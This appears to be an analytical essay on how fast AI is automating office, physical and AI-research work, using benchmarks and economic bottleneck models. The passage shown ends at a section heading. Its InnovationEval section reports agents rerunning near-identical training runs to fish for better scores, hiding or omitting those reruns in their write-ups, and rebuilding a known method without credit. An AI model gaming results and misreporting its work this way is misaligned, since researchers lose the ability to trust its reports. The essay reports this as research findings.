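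Physical work is still further behind, but it is catching up faster than almost anyone expected. On five robot benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% in August 2026 to 43% in November. It had risen only from 17% to 25% over the previous year. General language models now hold the first two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. This supports the idea of a common factor more than another mathematics score would, because robot control does not seem like an easy extension of text prediction.

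Playground, which offers to evaluate companies' robot models, says robot skill is now "outrunning coding". That can only refer to how fast robot skill is improving, since Playground also says that robots are slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved. A robot that completes a task 80% of the time would be of little use in a kitchen or a hospital.

### Which work lags, keeps pace or leads

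AI is further ahead at solving mathematical problems than at AI research. These problems can be stated exactly and solved by reasoning alone. Tightly specified accounting may also be closer to full automation than AI research is, because it leaves less for a person to do. Mercor's test supports this only for single tasks, though, and accountants also have to get missing documents from their clients.

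AI's ability at office work that consists mainly of text, forms and spreadsheets appears to be roughly level with its ability at AI research, or months behind. The best agent completed about 70% of ORGWorld's simulated workdays. Agents inside AI companies similarly do a lot of useful work but still need people to step in. Where firms need near-perfect reliability, as in payroll, the delay could be a year or two longer, even if the models understand the work.

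AI is clearly further behind in design, video, architecture and other work that depends on looking closely at things than in AI research. The gap METR measured for computer use in 2025 implies a delay of about two years at the old growth rate. That is still a reasonable guess for visual work, although the Remote Labor Index results are consistent with a shorter delay. AI is furthest behind in physical work, and its rate of progress there has changed so much in three months that any date would be mostly guesswork. Hardly any measurements exist for estimating the delay in management, nursing and much of the work that involves dealing with people.

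These differences support the view that AI will become superhuman at AI research first, but less strongly than METR's headline horizons suggest. The week-long horizon applies to well-specified programming tasks, and AI can also do accounting tasks that are specified just as well. In Epoch AI's office, AI succeeded at clearly defined tasks and failed at open-ended ones, which included both research planning and graphic design.

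## How uneven AI ability is within AI research

Under the stricter definition, a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must match the best human researchers in research taste as well as code output. When it arrives therefore depends on how far AI's weakest research skills lag behind its strongest, and on whether that gap is closing.

### A list of research tasks

The O\*NET database lists 15 tasks for computer and information research scientists, but they are too broad for tracking automation. The first is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's researchers therefore wrote their own list of more than sixty tasks, based on published work and brainstorming. One of its six categories covers operations, such as monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping the company's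 products online. The researchers split tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe, into especially narrow ones because people disagree about them.

Epoch AI then rated how far the AI of June 2026 automated each task. A rating of 0 means AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task, but a person does most of the work. At 3, it does large parts under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, and Epoch AI calls them quite subjective. Surveys of AI companies' staff, or logs of what they use agents for, could provide firmer evidence.

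An average of such ratings would be a poor guide to how close AI is to doing the whole job. If AI did 57 of 60 tasks by itself and was of only marginal use in the other three, the average would be 4.8 out of 5, yet people would still have to do those three tasks on every project. Some tasks may disappear, however. Human researchers write memos to summarise their results, but AI researchers may share theirs in other ways. Epoch AI also notes that automated research might not resemble human research at all, in which case a list of the tasks people do now would miss most of it.

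### Where OpenAI's agents need help

In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents finish its researchers' tasks without human help. The estimates ranged from 25% for tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, to 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

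Toner and colleagues expected the opposite order, with engineering coming before running experiments. Serving code is also a good example of the GPU engineering at which Lambert expects AI to be superhuman within a few years.

One explanation is that monitoring is often easy. Most of the time a run is fine, and the agent only has to read some curves and restart a failed machine. Serving code has to produce correct answers quickly on thousands of chips, so a single slow or faulty component can spoil the result. A shortage of money for agents is an unlikely explanation, since *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on them.

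METR's formula can be used to convert this difference roughly into months. A success rate of 79% means odds of 3.8 to 1, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3, so the odds differ by a factor of 11. If each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds by 1.8, that is about four doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach 79% on serving code about 15 months after they reached it on monitoring. This estimate ignores any difference in how long the two kinds of task take, but it suggests that delays within AI research could be about as long as the delay between AI research and much other office work.

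### Tests of judgement

Serving code is hard to write, but engineers can measure whether it works. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR also included tasks whose results people have to judge. In one, models had to design a new test of what AI can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments.

Checking an evaluation design takes judgement, because running a program can't show whether the test measures the right ability, whether a model could get a high score by some trick, or whether the result would be worth knowing. Skill at designing evaluations also affects how fast AI can learn other skills, because companies train models on tasks that have scores. An AI that could design good tests of research judgement would give its developers a way to train research judgement, but until then people have to design those tests.

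Press accounts of the results appear to conflict. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

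Both statements concern the same kind of task, and both could be true. A design might meet METR's standard without being one its staff would use. Or the first statement may describe mainly older models, since Newsroom America names Opus 5.5 only in connection with the second. Either way, the best models went from plainly inadequate to marginal in about a year.

The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This has some bearing on AI research, where people often have to assess an argument that no experiment will settle soon, such as one about whether a method will still work in a model a hundred times larger. But an AI company has data from smaller models to help it decide, which a philosopher usually lacks, so a model could still be a good judge of training methods even if it is a poor judge of philosophy.

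### InnovationEval

The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 suggested harder and more open-ended tests of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one that Epoch AI built, called InnovationEval. It tests whether an agent can make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper it has never seen.

The paper introduced a post-training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which trains a model on its own mistakes. The model looks at a failed attempt and the feedback on it, works out what it would have written with that feedback, and trains to write this the first time. Epoch AI asked two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight chips for about 16 days, and no internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, write the code,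 run the training, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

Epoch AI compared each agent's improvement over the existing technique with SDPO's. For example, if the existing technique scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent whose technique scored 55 would have achieved half of SDPO's gain.

On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's technique made training much slower, so Owen and Bye also compared scores after similar amounts of training time, and they excluded improvements that came from repeating runs. These adjustments reduced the figure to 15%. The technique also seems to have been a copy of earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

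Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Suppose a useless technique scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of twenty runs will then score almost 52 on average, an apparent improvement nearly a fifth as large as SDPO's in the example above. Both agents had recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns.

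The write-ups also described the techniques at length and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the cause, it weakens the argument that research can tolerate an unreliable AI because the team can discard its failures. If only one of an agent's twenty reported improvements is real, and each takes a researcher two days to check, checking them all takes forty days.

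### Knowing the answer

Epoch AI also tested newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't acknowledge this, even though it had searched its starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. No model matched the paper's score.

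In these attempts the agents already had the idea, so the results show how well they could carry it out. Fable 5.1 had a good idea but couldn't make it work. It wrongly concluded from its early failures that the method didn't work, when a more experienced researcher might have suspected a bug or a badly chosen setting. A project needs this kind of judgement many times after somebody has chosen the question, so dividing research neatly into ideas and execution understates how hard execution is. People who expect a long period of human direction usually assume that agents will soon be able to carry out whatever their human colleagues suggest.

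GPT-5.6 Sol had already done some post-training successfully. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that, given a brief prompt, Sol found suitable settings, selected the GPUs and ran the post-training script for a smaller OpenAI model. This was real and valuable work at an AI company, but Sol had a script to run, while InnovationEval required a technique that didn't exist yet.

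InnovationEval has so far used a single paper, so it is weak evidence about AI research as a whole. It also sets a high standard, because Epoch AI chose a technique that had succeeded, and most researchers with a few weeks and several thousand dollars of computing would probably not find anything as good. The result shows that the agents were well short of the best researchers, which is the level a SAR has to reach. It doesn't show that they were worse than a typical researcher, because no group of people attempted the same task under the same conditions.

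Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI can't simply repeat the test on them, because a model that has read about SDPO no longer has to discover it. Each generation of models needs a new target paper, so a higher score next year might only mean that the new discovery was easier. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test with more papers, which would make such comparisons more reliable. They also think the models they tested did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

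### Open-ended questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It calls these tests "shadow evaluations". The agents couldn't have read the papers, and each paper's own authors graded the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

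The graders had already answered these questions in their own way and may have undervalued a different approach, but they knew the subject well enough to notice an empty result, and conference reviewers often don't. Two papers are a very small sample, but the result agrees with InnovationEval's on the main point, that agents can keep a research project going for days without getting far. The two results seem to differ on engineering, but that may be because InnovationEval required agents both to write code that runs and to get a training method to work well, which is harder.

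FrontierML, a broader benchmark from the company Synthetic Sciences, consists of 25 machine-learning research challenges. Agents get 12 hours, powerful GPUs, and the freedom to develop their own experiments and measures. All five models tested fell below the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion essay to the shadow evaluations, argues that people have taken progress on easily checked tasks as a sign that automated AI research is near, although research can be much more open-ended. The warning is fair, but open-endedness doesn't fully explain the results of InnovationEval, where the agents had a clear goal and a numerical score. They struggled because every score required a training run and depended partly on luck, and a clear measure helps an agent much less when the agent can use it only a limited number of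 times.

### Capabilities research and safety research

AI companies do research to make models more capable and to make them safer. The safety research includes testing whether models deceive people and finding ways to control them. Many people expect AI to speed up the capabilities work first, because success there is easier to measure with test scores. High scores are weaker evidence of safety, because a safe model has to behave well even in situations that nobody thought of testing, and a model that deceives its testers might also score well.

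One forecaster scored five areas of capabilities research and five of safety research from 1 to 10 on seven factors that should make research easier to speed up, such as good feedback and plentiful data. The forecaster concluded that most capabilities areas would become ten times as fast before safety research did. The software around agents and the efficiency of training ranked first, and alignment theory, the abstract study of how to give an AI the right goals, ranked last. Pretraining was an exception among the capabilities areas because it needs so much computing power.

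The scores are rough because they came partly from the forecaster's own judgement and partly from language models. The conclusion also depends heavily on how much weight each factor gets. The two heaviest factors, weighted equally, were the quality of feedback and how little an area depends on computing power. Capabilities research averaged 7.5 for feedback and safety research 3.4, but for low dependence on computing power they averaged 4.5 and 8.1, so the two factors nearly cancelled out. Overall, capabilities research averaged 6.4 and safety research 5.2. Doubling the weight on computing power would change these averages to 6.0 and 5.9.

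*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, shows how well AI can do safety research when good benchmarks exist. In the experiment, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults in models, including deception, flattery of users and obedience to prompts designed to get around a model's rules. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour on one GPU, and used the benchmark scores to improve the method.

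The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't been using and on models up to 4.7 times as large, so these methods weren't just tricks for raising one score. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

These agents did better at safety research than InnovationEval's agents did at capabilities research, the reverse of what the forecast would suggest. This is partly because they had an easier standard to beat, since eight hours of work is much less than a published paper usually takes. The compute needed for each attempt probably mattered too. InnovationEval's budget of 3,000 GPU-hours would have covered 6,000 half-hour runs like the safety agents'. In both kinds of research, agents seem to do best where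 testing an idea takes little compute and they can do it many times.

Chen and colleagues deliberately left out problems that lack such tests, including how people can supervise a model with more expertise in a subject than they have, and how to find information a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. Slow progress on these problems wouldn't necessarily delay the automation of capabilities research, because a company can make a model more capable without solving them. The company could therefore have AI that outperforms its best capabilities researchers while people still do much of the conceptual work on safety.

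### Are the weak tasks catching up?

AI is getting better at the tasks it is weak at. Longer tasks are the only ones of these where there is good evidence that it is improving as fast as it is at its strong tasks. There isn't good evidence of this for choosing research questions. The best data on longer tasks come from OpenAI's researchers, again as EconoTimes reports them. The last column of the table below converts the success rates into odds.

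| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

Agents were worse at the longer tasks but improved at them slightly faster. With METR's factor of 1.8, these increases equal 1.8 to 2.2 doublings of the time horizon in seven months, or one doubling every three to four months. That is close to METR's own figure for tidier tasks, so agents seem to have started from a much lower level on real research tasks and improved at a similar rate.

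This comparison is imperfect because researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. The success rate would rise without better agents if researchers avoided tasks at which agents had failed, and it would understate the improvement if they tried more ambitious ones. Naam also calculates that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted, so much of the progress since March may have come in the spring.

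The Epoch AI study that found faster progress in programming and mathematics found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. This may be because models have to work on WeirdML without external tools, and recent training has not focused on working that way. Epoch AI also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

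Trends in judgement are harder to establish. METR's grades for evaluation design rose from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it over a year in which time horizons on programming tasks grew roughly tenfold, but nobody can convert that improvement into a comparable number. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The evidence on research taste is mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested models against the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also mention analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. The two findings are compatible if "taste" in those analyses means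 choosing the next experiment once somebody has set the goal.

That reading also fits the results from AI research. AI may well be improving about as fast at choosing the next experiment as at engineering, but the shadow evaluations suggest that agents struggle to answer a new question even when someone else chose it.

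## How human and automated research steps limit each other

Agents that write good code but choose poor questions can still speed up research, by an amount that depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of good questions. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the tasks in AI research and does them ten times as fast as people did, while people do the other 20% at their old speed. Research as a whole might then become only twice as fast or more than seven times as fast, depending on how far the faster tasks can make up for the slower ones.

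### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s, some computer designers wanted to make computers faster by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, objected that about 40% of the instructions a computer carried out were housekeeping, which apparently had to run one after another. Better design might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even with unlimited processors for everything else, a computer would therefore run at most five to seven times as fast. Amdahl concluded that work on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much.

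Amdahl's paper contains no equations, but later writers turned the argument into a formula, which Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives in its usual form. Applied to research, it is

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *m*) + *m* / *A*],

where *m* is the share of a project's time that went on tasks AI has taken over, and *A* is how many times as fast AI does them. In the example, *m* is 0.8 and *A* is 10. The human tasks still take 0.2 of the old time and the AI tasks take 0.08, so a project takes 0.28 of the old time and the team finishes 3.6 times as many. If AI becomes a hundred times as fast as people, the speed-up is 4.8. It can never exceed 5, because the human tasks alone take a fifth of the old time.

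The formula assumes that the researcher waits while the agents work. A researcher who starts a second project in the meantime can immediately reach five times the old output, but no more.

### How easily one task makes up for another

Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same fixed amount of each step, but in real research one step can partly replace another. A team with plenty of coding capacity but little time for judgement can run more variants of each experiment and think less carefully about which one to run.

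Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio between two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero, because each bicycle needs one frame and two wheels whatever they cost. Two brands of petrol have a very high elasticity.

The standard formula keeps this elasticity constant:

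output = [*m* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup> + (1 − *m*) × *H*<sup>*r*</sup>]<sup>1/*r*</sup>, with *r* = 1 − 1/σ.

Here *m* is the share of tasks that AI does, and *A* is AI's output on each of them relative to what people produced before. *H* is the same ratio for the tasks that people still do, so it is 1 if their work hasn't changed. The formula raises each task's output to the power *r*, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/*r*. Output was 1 before AI.

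At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, and raising a number to that power means dividing 1 by it. AI's 10 becomes 0.1, people's 1 stays 1, and the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. Dividing 1 by that gives 3.6. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5, so the formula averages square roots: 0.8 × 3.16 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.73, which gives 7.5 when squared. At an elasticity of exactly 1, *r* is zero and the formula is undefined, but as the elasticity approaches 1, the result approaches *A*<sup>*m*</sup> × *H*<sup>1−*m*</sup>, or 10<sup>0.8</sup> = 6.3.

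| Elasticity of substitution | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40 | no limit |
| 2 | 7.5 | 67 | no limit |

The elasticity makes a moderate difference when AI is ten times as fast and an enormous one when it is a hundred times as fast. If the elasticity is below 1, the human tasks set a ceiling on research output. At 0.3, output is almost at that ceiling when AI is ten times as fast. If the elasticity is 1 or above, there is no ceiling, and better AI always increases output.

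An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same figures as Amdahl's law, but for a different reason. Under Amdahl's law, steps can't replace one another at all, and research speeds up because people spend the time they save on the next project. In the table, people do no more of their own tasks than before, but AI's additional work partly makes up for that.

### Moving people to the remaining tasks

After AI took over four-fifths of its researchers' work, a company would give them other work to do. If it spreads them over the remaining fifth of the tasks, each of these gets five times as much human effort, so *H* rises from 1 to 5. With AI ten times as fast and an elasticity of 0.5, output is then 8.3 times the old level instead of 3.6. With AI a hundred times as fast, output is 21 times the old level instead of 4.8, and the limit on output as AI gets faster rises from 5 to 25 times. At an elasticity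 of 2, where people are less of a constraint, reassigning them raises output only from 7.5 to 8.9 times the old level when AI is ten times as fast.

These figures are too optimistic if human effort doesn't transfer well. An engineer who has spent ten years speeding up training code may be poor at choosing research questions. Even if all the engineers are good at it, five people discussing which experiment to run won't make the choice five times better. At an elasticity of 0.5, the likely gain is therefore between 3.6 and 8.3.

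AI may also help people with the tasks it can't do alone. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises models of this kind for leaving that out. If the division of tasks in the example stayed the same but AI made people twice as fast at theirs, perhaps by summarising results before a decision, output would rise from 3.6 to 5.6 at an elasticity of 0.5. That is more than the company would gain by making AI ten times faster again at the tasks it already does.

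### More tasks or better AI?

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses the same kind of formula to work out how much AI could speed up any field of research. The speedup depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which are stronger when the elasticity is lower. Jones assumes that a laboratory spends a fixed budget wherever it helps most.

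In Jones's main example, machines of all kinds already do half of the research tasks and account for a third of the spending, and the elasticity is 0.5. If those machines became infinitely productive, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. AI can take over only some of the machine tasks, since it can't replace a telescope or a centrifuge. If it took over half of the machine tasks, infinitely productive AI would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

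AI can speed up research much more by taking over human tasks. If AI is infinitely productive, the speed-up is 1 / (*k* × 2/3)<sup>2</sup>, where *k* is the share of their present tasks that people keep. This limit is 4 when AI takes over a quarter of those tasks and 225 when it takes over 90%. For progress to become ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least roughly half of the human tasks, however productive it is. Once it has taken over 80%, a tenfold rise in machine productivity is enough.

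Taking over tasks isn't enough by itself either. If machines took over every human task but were no more productive than today's machines, progress in Jones's example would again be only 2.25 times as fast.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar point about AI research. It distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research work AI does per chip. In its running example, a company has one human research team, and its AI can do 80% of the tasks and does as much work as eight such teams. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output starts at 8.3. If AI learns to do 90% of the tasks but has no more chips and is no more efficient, the same amount of AI work is spread over more tasks, and output rises only to 9, even with people moved to the remaining tasks. If AI instead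 becomes twice as efficient at the original 80%, output rises to 12.5. With both improvements, it rises to 16.5.

### Superhuman at most tasks and still dependent on people

At low elasticities, AI can be ten or a hundred times as fast as people at most research tasks while research as a whole becomes only a few times faster. Someone judging it task by task would call this AI superhuman, but whether it is a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on what it could do without people.

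Suppose that the AI in the example can also do the last fifth of the tasks, but only a tenth as well as people. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI alone produces 0.48 times as much as people alone, so the company would rather keep its human researchers. At an elasticity of 2, AI alone produces 6.7 times as much. Even at the lower elasticity, AI can produce about 1.3 times as much as people if the company puts 71% of its AI effort into the tasks it does poorly. This works only if a task such as choosing research questions goes better when more agents work on it.

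Strong complementarity between human and automated research steps makes it more likely that other office jobs will be automated before AI research or at the same time. A job with no step that AI does badly can be fully automated while AI research still needs people. Weak complementarity makes it more likely that AI research will come first, because AI then needs to be very good at most of the research, but not all of it.

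How much a company gains from an Automated Coder depends on the tasks that remain scarce. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these tasks weak links because they limit total output. They calculate that if software, which makes up about 2% of the US economy, became infinitely productive, total output would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at lower elasticities. Coding is a much larger part of AI research. By the same formula and elasticity, a company that spent half its research budget on coding would double its research output if coding became free and unlimited.

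### The argument from earlier automation

Research has already been automated a great deal. Erdil and Barnett point out that specialised libraries spared researchers much of their coding, language models then began to write code, and new equipment saved work in laboratories. None of this led to an explosion of progress, and they describe the benefits as rather marginal. They take this as a sign that research tasks are strongly complementary, though they consider the evidence low quality.

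Benjamin Jones gives some extreme examples. His computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that economists routinely need for large datasets and that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. He doesn't think AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, speeds up drug development very much, because developing a drug involves so many other steps. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones writes that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

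These examples are good evidence against a high elasticity. If calculation could easily replace thought, economists would have switched from thinking to calculating once calculation became nearly free. The examples are weaker evidence about what will happen when AI also does most of the other tasks.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models how growth depends on how many research tasks machines take over and whether they keep taking over more. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing too little of another. If machines take over a fixed share of tasks and then stop, research gets a one-off boost but grows no faster in the long run. If they keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, the same number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth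 is permanently higher. If machines take over every task, growth accelerates without limit.

The running example shows why the last few tasks matter so much. The table assumes an elasticity of 0.5 and AI that is infinitely fast at every task it does.

| Share of tasks left to people | Most output possible if people keep to their old effort per task | Most output possible if they move to the remaining tasks |
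|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 25 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |

Each time the human share halves, the ceiling in the last column quadruples. Earlier tools mostly improved machines' performance on tasks that were already automated, which does not raise the ceiling.

But automating a rising share of tasks doesn't guarantee explosive growth. Charles Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened. Yet even with that automation, total factor productivity grew by only about 1.2% a year on average. The share of tasks left to people halved about every 40 years, which was fast enough to sustain growth but too slow to make it explosive.

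Those estimates are rough. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a method they call heroic. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of their usual 0.3, the lost growth falls from 87% to 57%. The figures also describe business in general, and nobody has a comparable series for research. The share of research that people do may have fallen much less, because new tools create new human tasks. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the important ones. In AI research, checking agents' reports could become one of these new human tasks.

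The past is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how fast automated AI research would go. That depends on how quickly AI reduces the human share of research, compared with how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If that share halved every year instead of every 40 years, the experience of American business would be a poor guide.

### Can progress take off before the last task goes?

Charles Jones and Tonetti also simulate future economic growth, including the effects of automating research. If automation continues as it has in business generally, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry automates as fast as the computer industry did, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, and only if every essential task can eventually be done without people.

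Coey thinks this won't persuade people who expect fast progress. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at all tasks, whereas companies have a strong incentive to work on whichever task is holding them up. The model also has no separate loop in which AI research improves the AI that does the research.

Tadepalli's model does have such a loop. In it, the share of research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Progress can still accelerate without end, even with a fixed number of chips and researchers, if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the ceiling that the human tasks set on research and the work that AI does on the same chips.

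Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of effort doubles the human ceiling about 3.45 times but doubles the amount of AI work only 1.07 times, which is barely enough for the acceleration to occur. It occurs in 49% of the simulations. In this model, the human tasks are usually a smaller obstacle than the efficiency of AI. The central estimates would still support this at a much lower elasticity. If Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 replaced Tadepalli's 0.61 and nothing else changed, the 3.45 would fall to about 1.9, which is still above 1.07.

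The estimate for the human tasks is probably too optimistic, though. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons by assuming that AI takes over tasks in order of how long they take people. If research depends on a few tasks that are hard for AI for reasons other than length, such as choosing research questions, the human share will shrink more slowly than the time horizon suggests. Tadepalli's model also doesn't include the computing power that experiments need.

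### Many attempts in place of good judgement

Gustafson argued that Amdahl's law can underestimate the speed-up from parallel computing because people usually run a bigger problem on a bigger machine, for example by dividing a metal beam into finer pieces, while the formula assumes they run the same problem. When the problem grows, the parallel part of the work grows with it and the sequential part hardly does. Gustafson's team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a computer with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, so the formula predicts a speed-up of between about 110 and 200, but the team achieved more than 1,000 on all three.

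Similarly, a researcher who used to choose one experiment a day can choose a family of a hundred related experiments and let agents run them all, so each human decision covers much more work. But the other 99 experiments may teach the researcher very little, whereas a physicist knows that a finer grid gives a more accurate answer.

An AI can make up for poor research taste by trying more ideas, but the number it has to try rises steeply as its taste gets worse. Suppose the quality of an AI's ideas follows a bell curve, and a good researcher's average idea is two standard deviations better than the AI's average. About one in 44 of the AI's ideas will then be at least as good as the researcher's average. The share falls to one in 740 if the gap is three standard deviations, and to one in 3.5 million if it is five. If a small test of each idea costs $100, finding one that good would cost an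 average of $4,400, $74,000 or $350 million, respectively.

The number of attempts needed is probably higher. Tests are noisy, so the idea with the best score often isn't the best idea. If the error in a test is as large as the real differences between ideas, the top-scoring idea out of 1,000 will on average be 2.3 standard deviations above the AI's mean, instead of 3.2. And if similar models tend to propose similar things, as Lambert argues, a thousand agents will produce fewer than a thousand independent ideas. But if excellent ideas are more common than a bell curve implies, fewer attempts will be enough.

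Some ideas may be out of reach no matter how many attempts researchers make. The usual economic models of research add up researchers' effort, so they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and assumes that adding workers can't make up for a lack of the ability to do a task. That seems right for an idea that would never occur to any of the students, but too strict for choosing among twenty known training methods, since the students could test them all.

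### Reorganising work around the human step

A company can also arrange its work so that it needs people less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies work made up of a series of essential steps. If a person checks AI's output after every step, checking takes up much of the time AI saves. AI can instead do several consecutive steps as a chain, with a person checking only the final result, but an error becomes more likely as the chain gets longer.

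Suppose agents write the code for an experiment, run it, analyse the results and draft a report, repeating the work whenever a check reveals a mistake.

| Chance that AI gets each step right | Average checks per finished report, checking every step | Average checks per finished report, checking only the report |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| 90% | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 4.0 | 1.0 |

When AI gets each step right 60% of the time, checking only the report takes more human time, because the agents so often have to start again. At 90%, it takes about a third as much. The company should switch to checking only the report at about 63%. A small improvement in AI around that point can change how the whole team works, while a larger improvement well below it may change very little. Demirer and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why the gains from a new technology often arrive late and then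 come quickly.

Chaining can even lead a company to give AI a step that people do better. If such a step falls in the middle of a chain, handing it to a person means stopping, checking the work so far and starting again. Accepting slightly worse work on that step may be cheaper.

The gains from automation also depend on where the human steps fall. In a project where AI can do eight of the ten steps, it can do them in one unbroken run, with one check, if people do the first and last steps. If people have to do the fourth and eighth, the AI's work is split into three runs, each with its own check. AI research may therefore gain less from automation than routine office work. An insurer can often leave the difficult decisions to the end of a claim, while a researcher has to decide repeatedly whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug.

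Demirer and colleagues find signs of chaining in data on how people use Anthropic's models. People tend to give AI steps that are next to one another, and they are more likely to give it a particular kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. AI does fewer of the steps that suit it when those steps are scattered. The data cover many occupations but provide little evidence about AI research in particular, and some of the analysis relies on a language model's estimate of the order of the steps. The data also can't prove that chaining causes these patterns, since neighbouring steps may suit AI for reasons that the exposure ratings don't capture.

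Checking only the end result of research also depends on the final report showing what went wrong earlier, and one of the InnovationEval agents left its repeated runs out of its report. Companies may therefore need to keep some checks partway through, or have other agents inspect the full record, until they can trust the reports.

### How little anyone knows about the elasticity

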